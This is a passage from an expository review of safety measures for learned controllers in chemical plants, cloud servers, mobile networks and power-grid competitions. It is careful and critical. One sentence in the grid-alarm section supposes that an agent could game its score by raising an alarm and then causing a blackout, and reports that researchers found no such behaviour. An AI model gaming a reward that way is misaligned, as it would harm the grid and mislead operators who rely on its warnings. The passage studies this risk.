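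According to the consultant, ENEOS Materials calculated and approved the savings figure itself. The company knows its own steam bills and has a reason to get them right, though the project had also won it attention within its corporate group. The announcement doesn't give the dates, weather or output for the period of manual control. The BCOOLER trials, in which two controllers ran the same plant on alternate days, are a much better model for measuring a saving.

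Sakura said that by 2026 the controller had operated for more than four years without "model-related problems". One member of the plant's staff put its reliability at 100 percent. The controller's continued use is some evidence of its reliability, because ENEOS Materials pays for spoiled butadiene and would have little reason to keep a controller that often caused trouble. But the absence of "model-related" problems does not rule out failures of sensors, valves or communications, and a controller that responds badly to a stuck gauge can stop production just as one with a bad policy can.

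The published evidence comes from Yokogawa's announcements and customer interviews, the sponsored article, and a trade magazine's interview with a Yokogawa employee about an award. None of these contains an independent measurement or a failure rate. They also omit figures that would let an outsider estimate a failure rate, such as how often the rule-based limits blocked an action, how often an alarm sounded, and how often operators switched the controller off after the first 35 days.

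### Several controllers at Fadhili

In February 2023, Yokogawa began selling FKDPP as packaged software for small industrial controllers (Yokogawa, 2023). The largest use it has announced since is at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. In October 2025, Yokogawa reported that several coordinated FKDPP controllers were directly running the plant's acid-gas removal unit (Yokogawa, 2025).

Raw natural gas can contain hydrogen sulphide, which is poisonous and corrosive, and carbon dioxide. In an acid-gas removal unit, a solution of chemicals called amines absorbs both. Steam then heats the solution to drive the gases out, and pumps return it to absorb more. Using less amine and steam saves energy, but using too little leaves hydrogen sulphide in the product. The most energy-efficient setting may be close to the limit, as with the temperature of a server hall.

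Yokogawa took much the same approach as at Yokkaichi. It trained the controllers in a simulator, evaluated them, and connected them to its existing control system at the plant so that the established safety functions still applied. It introduced them in three phases, each covering more of the unit, until they controlled the core process.

Adding controllers in phases is especially useful when several share a process, because controllers that are each safe alone may be unsafe together. In an invented example, treated gas may contain up to 4 parts per million of hydrogen sulphide and now contains 3. One controller reduces the amine flow and another reduces the steam. Either change alone raises the level to 3.6, but together they raise it to 4.2. Adding one controller at a time lets engineers look for such effects while the rest of the unit behaves as before. The controllers could also avoid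 the problem by sharing their planned changes. Yokogawa's announcement describes its controllers as coordinated, while its consultant told Chemical Processing that they work independently and complement one another, but neither explains how.

The announcement reports savings of 10 to 15 percent in amine and steam and around 5 percent in electrical power, as well as a more stable process and far fewer manual interventions. The savings are probably linked, because a unit that circulates less amine needs less steam to heat it and less power to pump it. The announcement gives no figure for hydrogen sulphide in the treated gas, so a reader can't tell how much of the saving came from better control and how much from running closer to the limit. Yokogawa called the results initial and said that a detailed evaluation was still under way.

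## Learning on cloud servers and mobile networks

The controllers at Fadhili share one gas plant, where a serious mistake could stop production. A cloud company runs its service on thousands of similar servers, and a mobile operator on thousands of similar antennas. A bad decision on one of them slows service for some customers or cuts off their signal, but it seldom breaks equipment. Trial and error is therefore less risky than in a plant. It also has to run with far less supervision, because a controller that acts every 25 milliseconds makes about 3.5 million decisions a day.

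### Microsoft's checks for learning on a server

Each server in Microsoft's Azure cloud runs small management programs beside its customers' software. Wang, Berger and colleagues (2022) counted 77 of these programs and judged that 35 percent could benefit from learning on the server itself, though none did so at the time. *SOL* presents their framework for building programs that learn this way.

The learning has to happen on the server because there are too many measurements to send elsewhere and they soon go out of date. The model therefore depends on customers' workloads that engineers don't know in advance, so they can't fully test it beforehand. The controller also has low priority, so more urgent work can delay it at any time.

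SOL splits each controller into two loops that run separately. The model loop collects measurements, trains the model and makes predictions, while the action loop changes the server's settings. Developers have to provide for four kinds of trouble:

- **Bad input data.** A check discards invalid measurements, such as readings outside the possible range. If too few remain, the action loop receives a cautious default prediction.
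- **A poor model.** SOL regularly tests the model's accuracy. While the model is failing, SOL substitutes default predictions but continues the training, so the model can recover.
- **Late predictions.** Every prediction has an expiry time. If no fresh one arrives by a deadline, the action loop takes a safe action without it.
- **Harmful effects.** The action loop measures signs of harm directly, whatever the state of the model. If they pass a threshold, it takes corrective action and pauses the controller.

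Developers also write a clean-up function that stops the controller and restores the server's normal settings. Site engineers can use it at any time, even after a crash, without knowing how the controller works. This removes some of the hesitation that operators showed at Yokkaichi, where they phoned a colleague before switching their controller off.

### Three controllers with and without the checks

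Wang and colleagues built three controllers with SOL. One of them, SmartOverclock, uses reinforcement learning to set processor speed once a second, raising it only when that will make a customer's work run faster. It picks a speed at random in 10 percent of its decisions, or 8,640 times a day, compared with about 14 experiments a day for BCOOLER. It can experiment this often because a bad choice usually wastes only a second's worth of extra power. On a workload that alternated between bursts and idle periods, running permanently at top speed gave 13 percent more performance than SmartOverclock but used twice the power.

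SmartHarvest predicts how many processor cores customers will need in the next 25 milliseconds and lends out the idle ones. SmartMemory learns how often to check which parts of memory are in use, so the server can move less-used data to slower, cheaper memory.

The researchers then introduced faults on a test server.

| Controller and fault | Measure | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|
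| SmartOverclock: 5% of readings impossible | Performance lost | 17% | None |
| SmartOverclock: model always chooses top speed | Extra power | 268% | 18% |
| SmartOverclock: prediction 30 seconds late | Extra power | 36% | 3% |
| SmartHarvest: misleading data | Rise in 99th-percentile response time | Up to 40% | Under 10% |
| SmartMemory: workload that is hard to learn | Time within the service target | 66% | 90% |

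The misleading data in the fourth row come from the controller's own actions. Suppose a customer has eight cores and SmartHarvest has lent out three. If the customer uses all five that remain, the measured demand is five, although the customer may have needed eight. A model trained on such data lends out too many cores, which produces more misleading data. The check discards every measurement taken while the customer had no idle cores.

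SmartMemory needed checks on both its model and its effects. With only the effects check, it missed its target while the model stayed inaccurate and took several minutes to recover. Adding the model check prevented this because the controller stopped using the bad predictions.

These tests show that the checks work against faults their designers expected, but not how often other faults would occur in customers' real workloads. For example, a range check catches an impossible reading, but a counter that shows half the true value would pass. Still, adding the checks took little code, with SmartHarvest growing from about 1,900 lines to 1,990.

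Decisions about where to run computing jobs are slower, but bad ones can also harm customers. In *Energy-Efficient Task Scheduling for Data Centers via Dual-agent Constrained Semi-MDP Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ye and Strbac simulated scheduling at 15-minute intervals with job records from Alibaba. A shield ruled out servers without enough free capacity, and a learned estimate of lateness gave urgent jobs priority. The measure of missed deadlines ended at 0.18 with these protections, within the limit of 0.25, compared with 1.11 without them. Energy costs were also closer to the optimum than without the protections.

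### Enlarging a safe region one trial at a time

Engineers can run far fewer experiments on antennas than on processors. Castell Blasco and Bouton (2026), who work at the mobile-network equipment maker Ericsson, note in *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* that evaluating one new setting can take up to a day. Tilting an antenna's beam further down strengthens the signal nearby and reduces interference with neighbouring cells, but too much tilt leaves distant users without coverage.

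Safe Bayesian optimisation is a method for this situation. It looks for one good fixed setting instead of a policy.

1. Start with one or more settings that engineers know to be safe.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the measurements so far, which gives an estimate and a standard deviation for every other setting.
3. Subtract a multiple of the standard deviation from each estimate. A setting joins the safe region only if this pessimistic estimate meets the service limit.
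4. Try a setting from the safe region, add the result to the data and repeat.

*SafeOpt* is the best-known algorithm of this type. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) describes an extended version that tries only safe settings that might perform better than the best one so far, or whose measurement might show that other settings are safe.

As an invented example, suppose at least 95 percent of users in a cell must have a usable signal. At the present antenna tilt of 6°, 98 percent do. Before any measurement, the model's estimate was 95 percent at every tilt, with a standard deviation of 2 points. In the model, the percentages at two tilts d degrees apart have a correlation of ρ = e^(−d²/8). If measurements are exact, the estimate at another tilt becomes 95 + 3ρ percent, with a standard deviation of 2√(1 − ρ²) points.

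At 7°, ρ is 0.88, so the estimate is 97.6 and the standard deviation is 0.94. Subtracting two standard deviations leaves 95.8, so the controller may try this tilt. At 8°, the estimate is 96.8, but subtracting two standard deviations leaves only 93.6, so the controller may not try it. Suppose the controller tries 7° and finds that 97.5 percent of users have a usable signal.

| Tilt | Estimate before the trial | Pessimistic estimate before | Estimate after the trial | Pessimistic estimate after |
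|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7° | 97.6% | 95.8% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| 8° | 96.8% | 93.6% | 96.6% | 95.4% |
| 9° | 96.0% | 92.2% | 95.8% | 93.1% |

The controller may now try 8°, even though the estimate there has fallen slightly, because the uncertainty has fallen much more. It still has to avoid 9°.

### How pessimistic the estimate has to be

Subtracting two standard deviations is a rule of thumb. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) report that, to their knowledge, all earlier implementations of SafeOpt-type algorithms used such rules instead of the margins the safety proofs require. Without those margins, the algorithms lose their guarantee, and in numerical experiments the rules led to significant errors in the bounds even under fairly easy conditions.

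A valid margin depends on the reproducing kernel Hilbert space norm, which measures how large and irregular the unknown function is relative to the model's assumptions. Fiedler and colleagues argue that engineers currently cannot derive a reliable upper limit for this norm from what they know about a plant. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) instead estimates the norm from data, deliberately on the high side, and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe with high probability.

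Fiedler and colleagues propose a simpler safety test, which uses only the largest possible measurement error and the fastest rate at which performance can change. Suppose coverage changes by at most 2 points per degree and measurements are accurate to within 0.2 points. After the trial at 7°, true coverage there is at least 97.3 percent, so it is at least 95.3 percent at 8° and 93.3 percent at 9°. The test allows 8° and excludes 9°, as before. It fails if a building blocks the beam and coverage drops by 10 points within one degree, but engineers can look for such obstacles on a map, whereas they can't check a function's norm that way.

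Even a valid method may miss the best setting, because it can only expand outward from its starting point. If a tilt of 9° is unsafe and 11° is safe and better, the controller may never reach 11°. Castell Blasco and Bouton address this by copying ten tilt data points from the antenna with the most similar response to another setting, such as beam width. In one example, the copied data created three separate safe regions. In simulation, the method needed fewer trials early on than SafeOpt's extended version.

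The borrowed data also weaken the safety argument. A borrowed value of 97.5 percent at 7° would make 8° available on the first day, even if a building blocked the new antenna. Until the operator has measured the new antenna, it would be safer to use borrowed data only to decide which settings to test first.

### Adding causal knowledge

In a cloud radio access network, software on shared servers does much of the signal processing that each mobile base station used to do with its own equipment. Operators can therefore change how much computing power each station receives. *Causal Online Learning of Safe Regions in Cloud Radio Access Networks* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) presents a method called COL that learns which settings are safe. COL uses existing records and a causal graph, a diagram of which quantities affect which others, before it tries any new settings. The graph for the network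 studied has 220 variables and 367 connections.

The graph matters because ordinary records can be misleading. In an invented example, a station has one or two processor cores, and its load is low half the time and high the other half.

| Load | Delay with one core | Delay with two cores |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 ms | 10 ms |
| High | 60 ms | 40 ms |

Suppose operators usually add the second core when load is high, so 90 percent of the one-core records come from quiet periods and 90 percent of the two-core records from busy ones. The average delay is then 24 ms with one core and 37 ms with two, which makes the extra core look harmful. If the graph shows that load affects both the number of cores and the delay, the software can average each setting's delays at the two loads, weighting each load by how often it normally occurs. This gives 40 ms for one core and 25 ms for two. The correction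 works only if the records include both settings at both loads.

COL uses these corrected estimates as the starting point for a Gaussian process. For each setting, the process estimates the probability of meeting all the service requirements over a chosen period. A setting enters the safe region if this estimate, minus a margin, is at least the required level δ. COL then tries the setting in the region with the greatest uncertainty per unit of cost.

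Hammar and colleagues first compared COL with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian on a simulated group of servers that had to respond within 50 ms. The table gives the average number of unsafe trials before each method converged.

| Conditions | COL | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 6.1 | 60,342 | 63,272 |
| Changing | 19.8 | 23,412 | 64,293 |

The difference is very large, but the methods had different tasks. COL mapped the safe settings using a causal graph, while the other two searched for a policy that used few resources. COL also ran very few trials. The stated budget allowed at most 40, so if that budget applied to these runs, at least 15 percent of its trials were unsafe under constant conditions and about half under changing ones. An operator who counts each unsafe trial as an outage would find those rates far too high.

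The main experiments used a 5G testbed, in which two physical servers ran four base stations as software with simulated radio links. The reinforcement-learning methods would have needed over 250 hours on this testbed, so Hammar and colleagues compared COL mainly with a version of itself without the causal starting point. In one scenario, COL learned how uneven the load on neighbouring cells could become before one handed users to the other. The causal starting point made learning about ten times as efficient, and COL needed almost no unsafe trials. In the other scenario, COL allocated processor cores. The causal information made little difference there because the records covered only 0.6 to 1.0 cores, while the permitted range was 0.3 to 3.

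The tenfold gain depends on how the team collected those records. They ran the testbed for 168 hours beforehand and varied the load-balancing setting over its full range. On a live network, that week would have been an experiment too, and the count of unsafe trials leaves out any unsafe settings used during it. An operator whose past records already vary this much would benefit from COL, but the server-room records in earlier cases varied little.

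The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds. On the testbed, δ was 0.8, so a setting could count as safe with a 20 percent chance of breaking a requirement during a five-minute test. The confidence that the whole region met even this standard was 70 percent. The proof assumes a known limit on the same norm that Fiedler and colleagues consider impossible to derive. Its margin is also very wide: the number of standard deviations to subtract is the square root of

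2B² + 300γ ln³(t/(1 − α)),

where B is the limit on the norm, γ measures how much the data could reveal, t is the number of measurements and α is the confidence level. With γ = 1, t = 10 and α = 0.8, it is more than 130. A standard deviation of only 0.01 would then give a margin of over 1, and no probability could pass the test. The experiments probably used a smaller margin, and in that case the proof doesn't cover them.

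### Antenna tilt with existing rules as the standard

Two other Ericsson studies measure safety against the rules operators already use. In *Remote Electrical Tilt Optimization via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vannella, Iakovidis and colleagues (2020) trained a policy offline on data recorded under those rules. The policy may freely choose any action for which the data contain enough examples in similar conditions, but it must use every other action exactly as often as the existing rules would.

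Suppose the old rules tilt an antenna up, down or not at all with probabilities of 20, 10 and 70 percent, and only the downward move is rare in the records. The new policy must keep that move at 10 percent, but it can give the other 90 percent to whichever remaining action has the higher estimated value. This prevents the policy from preferring an action just because nobody has tested it.

In a simulated network of 21 cells, the average reward rose from −0.219 under the old rules to −0.151, close to the best possible value of about −0.141. The average of the worst 5 percent of runs also improved, from −0.309 to −0.224. However, the reward in the worst cell varied greatly with the number of examples the policy required. The published formula for counting similar examples may be wrong, perhaps because of a misprint. It adds up the distances to recorded states, so an unfamiliar state would appear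 to have more examples than a familiar one. Anyone reusing the method should check the formula.

In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Architecture for Antenna Tilt Optimisation*, Aumayr, Feghhi and colleagues (2020) let the policy keep learning while the network runs. One version of their filter predicts the results of the actions proposed by the learner and by the old rules, then carries out the action with the best predicted result. In simulation, this kept the learner's performance close to that of the old rules from the start, while an unrestricted learner began much worse.

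Another version hands over control gradually. At first the old rules make nearly all the decisions, and their share falls by ten percentage points whenever the average reward over the last two episodes is at least as high as over the two before. This worked in the simulation, but the test compares the system with its own recent past, not with the old rules. If rewards merely fluctuate, about half the comparisons will reduce the old rules' share, so the learner will have full control after about 20 comparisons even if it is no better. The share never rises again, so an operator would need a separate way to restore the old rules.

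Unlike COL, these methods don't need a causal graph or a numerical safety limit, but they need old rules that work. "No worse than before" is a sensible standard for signal quality, which operators can improve gradually. That standard gives less protection during a new kind of fault, when the old rules may also fail.

### Trying a controller on a few machines first

A company with many similar machines can introduce a controller in stages. It might put the controller on 100 of its 10,000 servers for a week, then on 1,000, and then on the rest. Software compares response times and errors on the trial servers with those on the others, and restores the old version if the trial servers do worse.

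A trial on 100 servers accumulates 700 server-days of operation in one week, while a single plant would take almost two years to accumulate 700 days. The comparison is fairer than most of those in the cooling and chemical cases, because the trial and comparison servers run at the same time. If the controller fails on every trial server, the failure affects only 1 percent of the fleet.

But 700 server-days of data from one week contain only that week's events, so a fault that appears when the clocks change will be absent. Wang and colleagues also point out that the meaning of a measurement can change between processor designs or operating systems. An update across the whole fleet could therefore corrupt every controller's data at once, even though each server trains its own model.

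Other problems appear only when most machines run the controller. Suppose 40 servers share a power circuit rated at 20 kilowatts, and each uses 400 watts normally or 600 when it runs faster. If one trial server speeds up, the circuit carries 16.2 kilowatts. If all 40 speed up during a busy hour after the full rollout, they need 24 kilowatts and the breaker trips. Wang and colleagues tested one server, reasoning that controllers on different servers are independent, but that holds only while the servers don't compete for a shared resource. Antennas are more closely linked, since tilting one changes the interference in neighbouring cells. A mobile operator would have to run the trial over a whole district and compare that district with a distant one.

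An outage at Google on 2 June 2019 shows how automation can make separate sites fail together. Maintenance software, which was ordinary automation rather than a learned controller, shut down programs that controlled network traffic in several locations at once. In its incident report, Google attributed this to two configuration errors and a bug that let the software stop groups of machines in different places together. Customers in several US regions lost data packets for three to four and a half hours. Engineers received an alert within two minutes, but the congested network also slowed the tools they needed to find the fault.

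A learned controller with access to every site could fail in the same way, and automatic rollback would help little if its commands had to cross the network that the controller had disrupted. SOL's checks avoid this dependence because they run on each server. A separate program could also limit how many servers may change their settings at once, whatever their controllers request. That limit must allow exceptions for emergencies, because a fault that affects every server may require all of them to return to their normal settings together.

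## Transmission grids and the operators who run them

A transmission grid carries high-voltage power across a whole country, and throwing a switch at one substation changes the load on lines far away. A grid operator therefore can't try a controller in one district and compare that district with another, as a mobile network operator can. For this reason, researchers have tested learned grid controllers mainly in simulators, and most of those who want to bring them into control rooms plan to have them advise a human operator.

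### What the operator does

Every line can carry only so much current before it overheats. If a line stays above its limit for too long, automatic protection disconnects it. Its power then shifts to other lines, which may overload in turn, and this can cause a large blackout.

Operators also have to keep the grid able to survive the loss of any one line, transformer or power station, a rule called N−1 security. Suppose two identical parallel lines can carry 100 megawatts each and are carrying 60 each. If one fails, the other has to carry 120, which is over its limit. The operator therefore has to hold the pair to 100 megawatts in total, half their combined capacity.

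Artelys, a company that builds optimisation tools for grid operators, describes the operators' work in its white paper *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024). A day ahead, operators use forecasts to find likely overloads and plan how to prevent them. They then make corrections in real time when a forecast is wrong or equipment fails. One correction is redispatching, an expensive measure in which operators pay power stations to raise or lower their output. Another is changing the connections inside a substation, which costs almost nothing.

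In a hypothetical example, two power stations producing 100 and 80 megawatts feed a substation with two outgoing lines, each limited to 110 megawatts. Power divides between the lines according to their electrical properties, which here puts 120 megawatts on line 1 and 60 on line 2. Most large substations have two busbars, the conductors that connect the stations to the lines. If the operator puts the larger station and line 1 on one busbar, and the smaller station and line 2 on the other, the lines carry 100 and 80 megawatts. This removes the overload without changing either station's output, but losing line 1 would now cut off the larger station.

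Choosing the split is difficult. A substation with a total of seven lines, generators and loads can divide them between two busbars in 2⁶ − 1 = 63 ways, and one with seventeen can do so in 65,535. A change at one substation also affects which changes make sense at the next.

### Learning to Run a Power Network

RTE, the French transmission operator, began a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network, in which entrants submit a program, or agent, to run a simulated grid. The grid had 20 lines in 2019 and 59 in 2020, according to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality (2022)*. By 2022 it had 186 lines and 118 substations.

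RTE's simulator, Grid2Op, runs in five-minute steps. The agent observes the flow on every line and all generation and demand. At each step it can change the connections at one substation and redispatch power stations within the limits on how fast they ramp up or down. It can also simulate an action's effect on the present state before taking it. Scheduled maintenance and unexpected failures take lines out of service for hours. The run ends as soon as any customer loses power, so disconnecting customers counts as failure here, whereas the load-shedding studies use it as an emergency measure.

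*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) analyses a 2020 competition that attracted over 300 participants. The competition scored each agent on 24 separate weeks. For each week, an agent scored −100 for an immediate blackout, 0 for lasting as long as an agent that did nothing, and 80 for completing the week. Cutting operating costs could earn up to 20 more points, but no participant earned any, so 80 was the practical maximum.

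In the robustness track, a simulated opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. In the adaptability track, agents had to handle shares of renewable power that had not appeared in their training. A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu won both, with average scores of 59.26 and 51.06. Nine of the 24 weeks in the robustness track went unfinished, almost all of them in winter, when demand was highest.

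The leading entries had a good deal in common:

1. If no line was close to its limit, the agent did nothing or restored the grid's normal connections.
2. If a line was close to its limit, the agent considered a shortlist of switching actions. The simulator allowed over 70,000, but every leading team had cut this to 1,000 or fewer beforehand.
3. A learned policy usually ranked the shortlist.
4. The agent simulated the most promising actions and carried out the one with the best predicted result.

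The top ten teams in each track all used the simulation step. Marot and colleagues write that the teams did not fully trust decisions made by reinforcement learning alone.

How much the learning contributed is less clear. The runner-up in the adaptability track used no learning. It simulated an ordered list of 200 good actions and finished less than two points behind Baidu. In the robustness track, the best entry without learning came fifth, 18 points behind, so learning seems to have helped more when lines failed without warning. Late in the competition, Baidu's agent gained about ten points from training that made random changes to its policy, as in the load-shedding studies.

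The simulation check was also unusually reliable, because the agents tested their actions on the same simulator that then ran the grid. A real operator's model never matches the grid exactly. Artelys, which won the 2023 edition, reports that its agent's score fell from 66.2 to 61.7 when the agent moved to a more realistic simulator than the one it had trained on, and that some retraining raised it to 63.3. The loss was modest, but both grids were synthetic.

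### Switching and redispatching together

The Austrian company enliteAI won the 2022 competition. Its agent combined a learned switching policy with an ordinary optimiser for redispatching, and used whichever performed better in simulation. Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues (2023) report in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* a survival rate of 82 percent, against 75 percent for the optimiser alone, with 60 percent lower redispatching costs.

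They then turned the agent into a planning tool with an adjustable preference for switching and tested it on 246 simulated days with overloads but no surprise failures. Remaining overload is shown as a percentage of the overload that occurred when nobody acted. Each of the other columns shows how much of one measure was used, as a percentage of the amount used by the plan that relied on that measure alone.

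| Preference for switching | Remaining overload | Switching | Redispatching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (redispatching only) | 0.68% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 0.48% | 2.8% | 95.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.39% | 56.6% | 20.4% |
| 0.75 | 0.37% | 84.6% | 3.4% |
| 1 (switching only) | 5.20% | 100% | 0% |

The mixed plans removed more overload than either measure alone, and the middle setting needed a fifth of the redispatching. An operator concerned about switch wear can choose a lower setting and pay more for power.

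The plans' main weakness was their dependence on the forecast. Fuxjäger and colleagues made switching-only plans for one forecast and ran them on another, with wind power 10 percent higher or lower, or with a quarter more wind in one half of the grid and a quarter less in the other. Over 75 percent of the actions still reduced overloads, but a small share did much worse than doing nothing, with overloads that the researchers call potentially disastrous. For a grid, that small share matters more than the average. The researchers suggest testing each proposed action against several possible futures before using it.

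### A budget of warnings

A person could take over when an agent is about to fail, provided the agent gives warning in time. RTE and its partners built a competition around this idea in 2021. In *Learning to run a power network with trust*, Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) expect operators to stay in charge for the foreseeable future, and argue that operators can trust an imperfect assistant if they know when to step in.

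An agent that sounded an alarm every five minutes would never miss a failure, but operators would soon stop listening to it. The organisers therefore gave each agent a budget representing the operator's attention. The budget held at most three alarms and recovered at 1.5 a day, so an agent that had used all three had to wait 16 hours before it could send another.

Each alarm also had to name which of three areas of the grid was in trouble. The ideal time was 35 minutes before the blackout. With ten minutes or less, the organisers judged, an operator can't study the problem properly, and an alarm an hour or more ahead is too vague to be useful. A week without a blackout earned the full 100 points for alarms, and a blackout without a valid alarm earned −200. Otherwise the score depended on the timing and the area:

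| Alarm sent before the blackout | Right area | Wrong area |
|---|---|---|
| 35 minutes | 100 | 67 |
| 30 or 40 minutes | 96 | 64 |
| 25 or 45 minutes | 84 | 56 |
| 20 or 50 minutes | 64 | 43 |
| 15 or 55 minutes | 36 | 24 |

These figures use the square of the timing error. The published formula uses the error itself, which would give 80 points instead of 96 for an alarm 40 minutes ahead, but the published results fit only the squared version.

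Alarms counted for 30 percent of the final score and the cost of running the grid for 70 percent. Over 24 weeks, an agent therefore scored 3.75 points lower if it failed to warn of one blackout than if it predicted that blackout perfectly. An agent could in principle have earned points by sending an alarm and then causing a blackout at the right time. Marot and colleagues looked for this behaviour and did not find it.

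The two best agents each completed 16 of the 24 weeks. The winner gave a valid warning before five of its eight blackouts, and the runner-up before four of its eight. In the winner's other three blackouts, the warning came only ten minutes ahead, typically just after the opponent had disconnected an important high-voltage line. The agents were worse at locating the problem than at timing the warning, as eight of the nine valid warnings have scores consistent with naming the wrong area.

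The winner searched up to four actions ahead and sent an alarm only if it found no sequence that would clear the overload. The runner-up reacted to overloads more directly and ran short of alarms more often. In one week, it used its last alarm 75 minutes before the blackout, which was too early to count, and had none left when the blackout was close.

The scoring penalised unnecessary alarms only through the budget. The winning agent sent about 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 80 over the whole test, and there were eight blackouts. Some of the alarms not followed by a blackout probably marked real dangers that the agent then escaped. An operator would still have had to stop other work to investigate each one, and might take later alarms less seriously after ten with no blackout.

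A further experiment by Marot and colleagues shows why good warnings are hard to produce. They attached a simple alarm rule to two agents, one that never acted and one that searched for good actions by simulation. Both agents failed in all 24 test scenarios. The rule predicted 14 failures of the passive agent and 10 of the active one. An improved rule, which also simulated the loss of each line the opponent might attack, predicted 21 and 13. A capable agent avoids the obvious failures of a passive one, such as an overload that nobody relieves, and fails in the complicated cases that remain. Those cases are also harder for the operator who has to take over.

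The 2023 competition added a requirement that agents raise an alert when they expected that they could not cope with a line failure in the next hour. This brought the task closer to the N−1 rule that operators already follow. Artelys scored 61.13 on alerts, and the next two entrants scored 48.97 and 46.55. Artelys won because of its alert score, since the runner-up did better on both of the other measures.

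### Benchmarks without the hand-made parts

Competition entries combine so many rules, shortlists and simulations that it is hard to tell what the learning adds. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) provides a standard set of tasks, built on Grid2Op, for comparing learning algorithms directly. The main measure is survival, the average fraction of a month that passes before the grid collapses.

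PPO, the standard algorithm from the Safety Gym experiments, kept a grid with 14 substations and 50 possible switching actions running for 74 percent of a month. With a rule that made it do nothing while every line was below 95 percent of its limit, it reached 99 percent. On the grids with 36 and 118 substations, no method exceeded 29 percent, or about nine days. Marchesini and colleagues limited training to 48 hours, so longer training might have raised these figures.

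Even an average survival of 0.99 is far below what a grid needs. If one month in fifty ended in a blackout halfway through, the average would be 0.99, and the operator would have a blackout about every four years.

The tasks also come in two constrained versions. One forbids the agent from leaving demand unmet or splitting the grid into islands, and the other limits line overloads. A Lagrangian version of PPO did badly on both, even on the smallest grid, and overloaded lines more severely than the unconstrained algorithms. Marchesini and colleagues suspect that the constraints made the problem too hard to optimise. The poor result on the first constraint is not very surprising, because its budget is zero and the Lagrangian update works badly with a zero budget.

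Real grids have several operators, each responsible for one area. *MARL2GRID-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) divides the grids among several learning agents and tests them on two years of data. The table gives survival for two of the tasks. MAPPO is a multi-agent version of PPO.

| Controller | 14 substations, switching | 118 substations, changing generation |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0.18 | 0.29 |
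| One agent (PPO) | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Several agents (MAPPO) | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Best constrained version | 0.19 | Not tested |

On the small grid, several agents did much better at switching than a single agent, but MAPPO failed at switching on a grid with 118 substations. The researchers give several reasons. Useful sequences of switches are extremely rare among so many options. An action that relieves one area may overload a distant line, and the agents struggle to connect the overload to that action. Early mistakes can also leave the grid in a state from which it can't recover. Changing generation is easier because each power station adds only one more number to choose.

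The rule of doing nothing while lines are safe greatly helped the single agent in *RL2Grid*. When several agents trained together on the switching task, however, the same rule cut their survival during training to about 0.2, because it left them fewer chances to practise moves that needed coordination.

The low scores on large grids are consistent with enliteAI's 82 percent, because the competition entries had hand-picked actions, an optimiser and a simulation check at every decision. The low scores suggest that these additions account for much of the entries' performance. The benchmarks also don't require full N−1 security, as operators do. *MARL2GRID-TR* does not yet enforce it explicitly. In the 2021 competition, the opponent attacked about once a day and chose among only ten lines, so an agent could leave the grid exposed to the loss of some other line for the whole week without losing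 any points.

### A shield based on simulation

Grid2Op can test an action before it takes effect, so it can also serve as a safety filter. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) uses such a filter, called a shield, to check the actions proposed by a high-level policy. The policy proposes either doing nothing or disconnecting one line. The shield simulates the proposal one step ahead and rejects it if any line would exceed 98 percent of its limit, in which case the agent does nothing for that step.

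Malik trained the policies on the grid with 14 substations and tested them with a line forced out of service, in runs of 200 steps (just under 17 hours).

| Controller | Steps survived | Average peak line load | Rejections per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-level policy | 50 | 121% | None |
| Single-level policy with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| High-level policy with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

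The shield tripled the survival of the single-level policy, yet lines still went well over their limits, probably because the shield replaces rejected actions with doing nothing. If the outage has already overloaded a line, doing nothing leaves it overloaded. The shield can block actions that would make things worse, but it can't supply the corrective action that a grid in an emergency usually needs.

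The high-level policy with the shield survived every run, but the shield intervened only once in four runs, so most of the improvement must have come from the policy. Malik gives no result for that policy without the shield in this test, which would have shown how much the shield contributed. On a larger grid that none of the policies had seen in training, the complete system lasted all 200 steps with an average peak load of 87 percent. The single-level policy without a shield also lasted all 200 steps, at 88 percent, so the test was too easy to tell them apart.

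The paper is a single-author preprint with placeholder text where its figures should be, and its numbers need to be independently replicated before anyone relies on them. The design is still sensible, and it resembles the competition winners' approach of simulating actions before taking them.

### How close this is to a control room

AI4REALNET, a European research project on assistants for power grids, railways and air traffic control, comes closest to connecting simulator research with control-room work. It runs from October 2023 to March 2027 with a budget of about €4 million, and its partners include RTE and the Dutch-German grid operator TenneT.

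The project's grid assistant is called AINETUS. *AINETUS*, a presentation by project coordinator Bessa, describes its parts: learned agents that suggest actions, a module that predicts when an agent will fail, fast estimates of power flows, and a screen where operators can see and adopt the suggestions. People remain accountable for the decisions. The team has released the software as open source through LF Energy, a foundation for shared energy software. Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* adds that one of the project's two grid uses is to move the assistant from simulation to real conditions, where it alerts the operator when the available data are too poor for it to act alone.

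Bessa's presentation gave April 2026 as the planned date for integrating the parts on a virtual machine at RTE. The software would then run on a grid operator's computers, but a virtual machine for testing is still several steps from live switching. Artelys is also developing a decision-support tool with TenneT that plans substation connections a day ahead, which gives staff hours to examine each suggestion. *MARL2GRID-TR* proposes the same order that engineers followed at Yokkaichi: simulation, then shadow mode, then use behind safety filters. Fuxjäger and colleagues, whose agent had won the competition, wrote in 2023 that use in a real control room was still a long way off.

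A system that advises operators is more practical on a grid than it was in Google's data centres, where operators asked for automation instead. The cooling controller there made 288 decisions a day. The winner of the 2021 grid competition made about 23 changes a week, or about three a day, which is few enough for a person to review each one carefully. The simulated grid was small, however, and a national grid would need more changes.

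### The operator as the last safeguard

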